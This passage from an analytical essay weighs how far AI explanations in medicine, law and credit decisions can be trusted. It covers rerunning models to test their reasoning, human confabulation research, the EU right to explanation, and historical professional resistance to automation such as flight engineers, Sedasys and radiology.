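so the rule that Zhou and colleagues used would often credit the suggestion with too much. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measures the effect of hints on small models with up to 500 runs for each version of a question, which narrows the margin of error to about 4 percentage points.

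Investigators can use the same method to look for discrimination, changing only a patient's sex or an applicant's name to see whether the decision changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests clinical answers in roughly this way by adding a description of the patient's background.

A shortcut is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues had ten models edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, 2026). Larger models succeeded more often. But the model's suggestion is only a good guess about what to test, and someone has to run the model again on the edited text to see whether the verdict changes.

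All this depends on keeping both the model and its inputs. Nobody can run the case again if the developer has retired the model, or if the clinic saved the answer but not the documents the model used. A regulator that wants explanations could therefore start by requiring companies to keep every model version they have used on patients or clients in working order for as long as someone can sue.

So the second premise is too strong. Nobody can fully explain a language model's mistake in terms of its weights, and the model's own explanation is unreliable. But investigators can often identify the cause, in the sense that an engineer or a court needs, by running the model repeatedly.

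### People also invent reasons

In the 1930s the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord so that it swayed. Most then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swaying cord when he asked how they had thought of the solution. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging through trees.

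Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used this experiment in their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, along with one of their own in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about what usually causes such choices, as an onlooker would, instead of observing the causes directly. Claude's story about carrying the 1 fits that description well.

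Critics replied that a choice between identical stockings reveals little about careful thought. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to while solving a problem, even if they later misjudge what influenced them. The results with hints are similar, in that the steps of a calculation appear in both people's and models' explanations more reliably than a nudge does.

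An explanation from a doctor or lawyer is therefore weaker evidence than the first premise assumes, but questioning a person still has advantages. A doctor may remember details that no record contains, such as that the patient looked grey or that the laboratory phoned. A model asked about an old conversation can only generate a new answer from the text it is given. A witness also has something to lose by lying. The judge in *Mata* compared Steven Schwartz's changing accounts with the chat and the dates of the filings, and the contradictions helped to show bad faith.

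However, it could be easier to investigate whether prejudice affected a particular decision if the decision was made by a properly preserved model rather than a person. Investigators can give the model the same case 500 times, changing only the patient's sex, which they can't do with a doctor.

Appeal courts have long assessed a judge's written reasons by whether they support the ruling, not by whether they describe what went on in the judge's head. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) makes a similar point about credit scoring, arguing that the law needs a justification of the decision more than a generated explanation. Anyone can check a legal argument against the statute, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a sound justification can hide a bad motive. A lender may refuse someone because of her surname and then cite her low income, so the decisions need to be audited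 as well.

### Accuracy or explanation

The philosopher Alex London disputed the first premise in a 2019 article on black-box medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, which they use for bipolar disorder. They rely on both drugs because trials showed that the drugs help. Plausible explanations have often supported treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that where medical knowledge is incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Waymo's cars have similarly earned some trust through their record on the road.

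In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that anyone can read. An added explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that is right 90% of the time misleads people in the other 10%, and they don't know which cases those are.

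Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. A simple rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. A defendant can check those facts, whereas a typing error in one of COMPAS's many inputs may go unnoticed.

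In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the hospitals' records, because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care and did well. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of them home. The most accurate model, a neural network, had probably learned the same rule, but nobody could check, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

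London could answer that he asks for accuracy in actual use, and that a proper trial would have revealed the danger. But the trial would have needed to include enough patients with asthma, and the evidence might have been their deaths. Researchers could find the danger by reading the model, without putting patients at risk. Explanation is therefore most valuable for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to find by testing.

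Rudin's advice is hard to apply to language models. Her examples use tables of data in which each column has a clear meaning, and nobody knows how to write a short, readable rule for talking with a worried patient. But a system can use the model only to handle language and use rules to make the decision, as Garfield.Law's largely does. Doctronic could do the same with renewals by having the model interpret the patient's answers and then applying a published list of rules to decide whether to renew. An engineer could then trace many of the errors, though not those in which the model misunderstood the patient.

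Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in 2021 that adding explanations to black-box medical software can make matters worse. One common method produces a heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the software's output. The map doesn't show what in those parts mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was what they would have noticed themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough testing instead, and thought explanations were more useful to developers looking for faults than to doctors making decisions about one patient.

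Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested such heat maps in 2023 on 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed written cases with X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased AI system lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over advice alone could have been due to chance. A heat map is much cruder than a paragraph of fluent reasons, but the paragraph may well be more persuasive, which is a drawback when the advice is wrong.

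### The right to an explanation

Even if accuracy were enough to justify using a system, a person it turns down may be entitled to reasons. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how the firm had judged her. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a way she can understand (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

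The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A firm that scores people with a formula can give one by describing the formula, but a firm that used a language model could not safely rely on the model's own account. The court also suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result, and a firm can find this out for a language model too by running it repeatedly with different data.

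This ruling concerns the EU's data protection law, whose rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human signs off on. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

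Annex III lists the high-risk areas, which include the administration of justice and access to essential services (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). It would cover a court that used a model to help interpret the law, and probably also an arbitration body in Europe that used something like the AAA's AI arbitrator. In medicine, the list covers emergency triage and eligibility for public health care but not ordinary diagnosis, so Article 86 would probably not help the man with the bleeding stomach even if he lived in Munich. The list does not cover a cockpit assistant.

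It is also unclear when the right takes effect in practice. The Act as a whole has applied since August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but did not mention Article 86. The right therefore formally exists already, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right's practical reach depends on the later date.

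In support of this reading, a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies them is among the postponed provisions. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the later date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Someone refused a benefit this month could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which is in force, but a court would have to settle the point.

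Even a true explanation can be useless to the person who gets it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for American public housing. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A small Google model, given the rules and the application, explained that the assets were too high. If the family spends enough of its savings to get under the limit and applies again, it will still be refused because of the house.

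When an application is refused on several independent grounds, an explanation helps only if it names something the applicant can change for each one. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. The best models gave a usable explanation in 92–99% of such refusals, and the weakest in only 23%. Checking whether the stated reasons were true was no better than chance at finding the useless explanations. Most of the weaker models improved when the prompt asked for every rule that had led to the refusal.

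## How much weight the professions' own view deserves

Professional bodies mostly advise against letting a language model work unattended. Some people treat that advice as evidence, because doctors and pilots know what goes wrong in their work. Courts also use a profession's normal practice to decide whether one of its members was careless. Some critics of AI want professional bodies to be able to veto any system before it starts work. Advice can be good evidence without justifying a veto, because a body with a veto does not have to give good reasons.

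In two older disputes, a profession argued that a machine could not safely replace one of its members. Neither involved a language model, but both show how such advice has turned out.

### The airliner's third seat

Many airliners once carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems while the two pilots flew. In August 1980 the FAA certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout. The task force had 120 days to judge the DC-9-80 and the next generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

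*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) set out the arguments for and against a third crew member in the cockpit. The unions argued that two pilots could become overloaded at difficult moments, that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted, and that a third person could help to avoid collisions by watching for other aircraft and could assist if a pilot collapsed. Manufacturers, airlines and many other pilots replied that automation had removed most of the flight engineer's work, and that a bored third person could distract the other two.

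The task force compiled its own record of 230 accidents involving American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted 74 of them as crew-related, because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
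| All accidents per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

In crew-related accidents, two-person crews look safer per departure but three-person crews look safer per hour, because three-person crews flew longer flights. Dividing the first row by the third gives an average flight of about 0.9 hours for two-person crews and 1.8 hours for three-person crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so long flights add many fairly safe hours. McLucas and colleagues therefore preferred to count departures. Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 explained most of it.

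They concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third would not be justified on safety grounds. They expected the same of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification.

Some of the evidence favoured the unions. When three-person crews voluntarily reported near-collisions that they had noticed in time, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. Two-person crews also reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and crews choose what to report.

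Airlines flew all these jets with two pilots, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared. Fatal accidents per flight have since fallen to a small fraction of the 1981 rate. Better engines, collision warnings and training contributed to that fall, so the record shows that flying with two pilots can be very safe, but not that the third person never helped. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same faulty 737 MAX landed safely with a third pilot in the cockpit.

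ALPA, which now campaigns to keep the second pilot, says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it came to accept two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe.

The unions were better at identifying hazards than at choosing a remedy. McLucas and colleagues rejected their call for a third crew member but agreed that crews faced too many distractions, and recommended faster work on collision avoidance and more involvement of ordinary airline pilots in certification. They also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not. Experience had taught pilots to trust the crew size they knew, so a vote among them would have depended partly on which aircraft they flew.

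### A sedation machine that few hospitals used

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations. A nurse supervised it, so an anaesthetist did not have to sedate each patient. An FDA advisory panel recommended it in May 2009.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that Sedasys had too little safety data, offered limited monitoring of oxygen and carbon dioxide, and could not manage a patient who lost consciousness (*ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, Becker's Hospital Review). The FDA then rejected the machine and asked for data with anaesthetists in the control group (*Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, Becker's ASC). The main trial had compared Sedasys with older sedatives that clinics give without an anaesthetist. This was a fair comparison for those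 clinics, but it could not show whether the machine matched the specialist it might replace.

The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults, according to its summary of the approval (2013). In *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), Johnson & Johnson promised fewer risks from oversedation and faster recovery. The company launched Sedasys in October 2014 and withdrew it in March 2016.

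Price was probably not the main obstacle. Press reports in 2015 put the machine's cost at about $150 per procedure, while an anaesthetist could cost up to $2,000. However, the clinic buying the machine did not necessarily keep the savings. American anaesthetists often bill separately, so much of the savings would have gone to insurers and patients.

There is little sign that poor performance ended Sedasys either. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* describes a 2015 recall, made because disinfectants not specified in the instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic. That fault was unrelated to how the device chose doses. Its narrow approval mattered more, because a clinic still needed an anaesthetist for sicker patients and deeper sedation.

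Ethicon's spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on other devices, and only a handful of facilities were using Sedasys, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. *Case study*, by the American government statistics agency NCSES, gives the root cause as a lack of market demand, and lists the anaesthetists' opposition and the small number of permitted procedures under that heading. Weak demand and the anaesthetists' opposition are hard to separate, since hospitals ask their own anaesthetists before buying such a machine. Weak sales therefore can't show that the anaesthetists were right about safety, but they do suggest that a profession can help to stop a product that a regulator has approved, even without a legal veto.

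### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

Outsiders can also be badly wrong about a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Both periods have passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,200-plus training places in radiology and had trouble filling radiologist vacancies. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

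He was talking about image recognition, not language models, but he mistook one task for the whole job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, perform biopsies and discuss findings with other doctors. Doctors may also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper and faster. If hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage would have begun around 2021, because a new radiologist trains for about five years after medical school. Reversing the decision would have taken just as long.

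The forecast's failure is a good reason to ask people who do a job what it involves before predicting that a machine will take it over, though it does not prove that radiologists will keep their role.

### Official positions and daily practice

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", the AMA announced. The policies also call for regulations requiring physicians to lead any use of AI in health care, according to Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

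The detailed rules leave more room for autonomous systems. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) quotes the AMA's standing policy that, "with few exceptions", a qualified human should be able to override a model's medical decisions. That person must be a licensed doctor who could provide the same service without AI. The policy also requires developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for their failures and carry insurance, which suggests that the AMA expects some such systems to exist.

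The AMA's more recent statements are harder to reconcile. In August, in a framework on AI and the role of doctors, it insisted that doctors stay central to care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In October it published another framework, for AI agents, under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, from November, gives the AMA's answer as "Not AI". Good trial results could satisfy the October framework but not the November policy. The two are compatible only if a system can have clinical authority without a licence, for example because a company or a doctor is accountable for it.

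The World Medical Association, which brings together national medical associations, takes a position similar to the AMA's June policies. Its statement, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2025, treats AI as a complement to doctors' judgement rather than a substitute for it.

Practising doctors already use the tools. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice. The AMA's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

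Most of these doctors saw AI as an advantage for patient care, but 70% were clearly concerned that students and trainees would lose skills. Only 28% had the same concern about their own skills. They may be right that they are less at risk, since they learned before the tools existed, but people also tend to think they resist bad influences better than others do.

The survey also asked doctors what would help them adopt an AI tool. Most (88%) said it was important that a trusted organisation had validated the tool's safety and effectiveness. Fewer than half said the same about a recommendation from leaders in their field or from other doctors they knew. So the doctors gave more weight to evidence than to professional opinion.

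The survey cannot show how many doctors would accept unattended AI, because none of its questions covered this. Its respondents were volunteers, who may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

Lawyers' use of AI has also grown quickly. In an ABA survey of about 500 lawyers in 2024, 30% said their offices used AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier. Use has probably risen a good deal since.

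Official rules are a poor guide to what lawyers do with a model's output. *Professional associations are reasserting AI guidance* (Allen, 2024) describes how regulators of several professions were telling members to check every word a model wrote. The lawyers in the Mississippi case fell short of that rule when they signed briefs they had not reviewed.

### When a court can overrule a profession

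The difference between policy and practice matters in court, because the standard of care depends largely on custom, meaning what competent practitioners normally do. English law long gave custom great weight. In 1954 John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. His doctor had given him no muscle relaxant and had not held him down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. At the 1957 trial, which Bolam lost, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors would act differently.

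The House of Lords limited that rule in *Bolitho* in 1997. A two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but argued that she would not have put a tube in his windpipe anyway, and that a competent doctor could have made that choice. Experts disagreed. The Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, for instance if the experts have not weighed the risks against the benefits. They expected such cases to be rare. They found the hospital's experts reasonable, so the family lost.

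An American court went further in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. The weather service had broadcast warnings by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs nearby took shelter. A good receiver was cheap and would have saved the barges, but the tugs' owners could argue that hardly any company supplied its crews with radios. Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that this was no excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices.

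American courts have usually given doctors who follow their profession's custom more protection than tug owners who follow theirs, but not always. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had followed the custom of not testing patients under 40, since the disease affected only about one in 25,000 of them. The Washington Supreme Court found them negligent anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Critics objected that the court had ignored false alarms, which matter a great deal when a disease is so rare.

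### How using AI could become a duty

Courts could come to require AI in two ways, the slower of which is through custom. If most doctors let a model check new prescriptions for drug interactions, a doctor who doesn't will have to explain why. Official opposition would not prevent this, because experts testify about what doctors do. The AMA's policy that doctors should not be penalised for avoiding AI applies only while standards of care are "in flux". In law, ABA Formal Opinion 512 already accepts that lawyers may one day need such tools to do some tasks competently.

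The faster way is the one Hand took. In a later case he put the test as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a model checks each new prescription for $1, and in one case in 20,000 it prevents an injury that costs $50,000. The expected saving is $50,000/20,000 = $2.50 per prescription, so skipping the check looks careless.

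False alarms can reverse this result. If the model wrongly questions 10% of prescriptions, and each false alarm costs $6 of a doctor's time, the total cost rises to $1.60, which is still below $2.50. If it wrongly questions 30%, the total is $2.80, and a doctor could reasonably choose not to use it.

A court would need real figures for such a calculation, and few exist. The randomised trial in Kenya did not establish that AI advice reduced treatment failures. A doctor there could therefore hardly be negligent for working without it, though that would change if a large trial showed a clear benefit.

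A duty to use AI would not require letting it work alone. Judge Hand's ruling that tug owners should have carried radios still left captains in charge of the tugs. Removing the doctor would need separate evidence that the doctor's checks do more harm than good, or that patients would otherwise get no care.

### Are professionals protecting their incomes?

The Cicero Institute, a conservative American think tank, thinks professional resistance is largely about money. In *Unleashing Clinical AI*, it promises to protect entrepreneurs from the "turf wars" of established professions. Its model state bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license AI systems to provide care and forbid regulations from protecting the economic interests of human practitioners. The bill would also create a board of technologists and clinicians, and any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds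 majority on this board.

The charge has some historical support. The AMA has long campaigned against letting nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. In a randomised trial published in 2000, researchers assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or to doctors with the same powers and found no significant difference in the patients' health after six months. One trial does not cover every kind of care, but the AMA's opposition has changed little in response to such results.

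Doctors have welcomed AI for notes and summaries, which earn them nothing, and have been slower to use it for diagnosis. This pattern also fits the charge of self-interest, but concern for patients would produce it too, because an error in a summary is usually less dangerous than an error in a diagnosis.

A better test is a task where doctors' financial interests and safety concerns would lead them to different positions. American doctors often renew prescriptions between visits without payment, and many would be glad to lose the chore. So income alone does not easily explain why the Utah board objected to AI renewals, unless its members feared that AI would take over paid work next or wanted patients to book a paid visit. Groups with less income at stake have also objected. In Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, 11 organisations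 from various sectors asked medical boards to oppose such systems until someone had reviewed their safety and legality.

McLucas and colleagues refused to settle the dispute between pilots and manufacturers by judging their motives. They pointed out that pilots would lose their jobs if needless costs ruined the airlines, and that manufacturers would lose sales if their aircraft crashed. This argument is slightly too strong, because a third salary is certain and a crash is unlikely, so each side could still have underestimated the other's case. But they were right to examine the accident data instead, because the data didn't depend on anyone's motives.

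Cicero's supporters also have interests. *Unleashing Clinical AI* offers investors certainty and a limit on some damages, and addresses its closing advice to "innovators". The bill's voting rule is also lopsided, because restricting a system would take six votes on a board of nine, so four members could block a restriction that the other five thought urgent. Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from their union, AFT, object that the bill would weaken protections for patients.

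Practitioners notice failures that tests miss, which is the best reply to Cicero. Utah's board members pointed out the problem with flecainide, which no agreement rate between doctors and Doctronic's AI would have revealed because the drug list came before any renewals. This is a reason to hear what practitioners have seen, but it doesn't support every conclusion they draw from it.

### When a consensus is good evidence

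A simple calculation shows why the same objection can mean a lot or very little. Suppose that a new system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that a professional body would oppose 95% of unsafe systems. Let q be the share of safe systems that it would also oppose. If it does oppose this one, the chance that the system is unsafe is

0.95 / (0.95 + q)

If the professional body opposes only 20% of safe systems, its objection raises the chance that this system is unsafe from 50% to 83%. If it opposes 80% of them, the chance rises only to 54%. The objection is strong evidence only if the body would probably not have objected to a safe system.

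Nobody knows q for the AMA, but a professional body can show that its own q is low by saying in advance which results would change its position. The October framework is a step towards doing this. A rule that AI can never hold a licence is not evidence about whether a particular system is safe, because the rule would apply equally to a safe one. There may be other reasons for such a rule, such as keeping a person answerable, and people should judge it on those.

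By the same reasoning, a profession's approval can be very informative when it goes against its members' interests. If anaesthetists had recommended Sedasys after using it, hospitals could have trusted that recommendation more than the manufacturer's announcement.

Practitioners also need to have seen how their judgements turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only where the work has regular patterns and experts get good feedback. A nurse who cares for patients after sedation soon learns which signs mean trouble. Doctors can use their knowledge of patients to predict what could go wrong when a language model renews thousands of prescriptions unattended, but hardly any have seen how often it does.

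The number of people who agree matters less than whether they reached their views separately. If 1,000 doctors have read the same position statement, their agreement may add little evidence beyond the statement itself. The pilots of 1981 had each learned from years of flying, yet their opinions depended partly on the crew size they were used to. Agreement between doctors who use a system and doctors who don't would be more convincing.

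Under these conditions, specific warnings from experienced practitioners deserve more weight than general statements about the role of a profession. The conditions also count against a veto, because it would give both the same force. But a state that refuses the profession a veto should not ignore its view. Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical board, told Perrone that the board had in effect been told it had no say, and none of the five AI specialists who oversee the trial is a doctor.

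The FDA's handling of Sedasys offers a compromise. When faced with demands that anaesthetists be involved, the agency asked for a comparison. A licensing board could similarly be allowed to name a danger that a company must test before it stops checking decisions in advance. For example, the Utah board could test its fear about outdated treatments by requiring Doctronic to compare a random sample of its renewals with the patients' full medical records and publish how many of the treatments a doctor would have changed.
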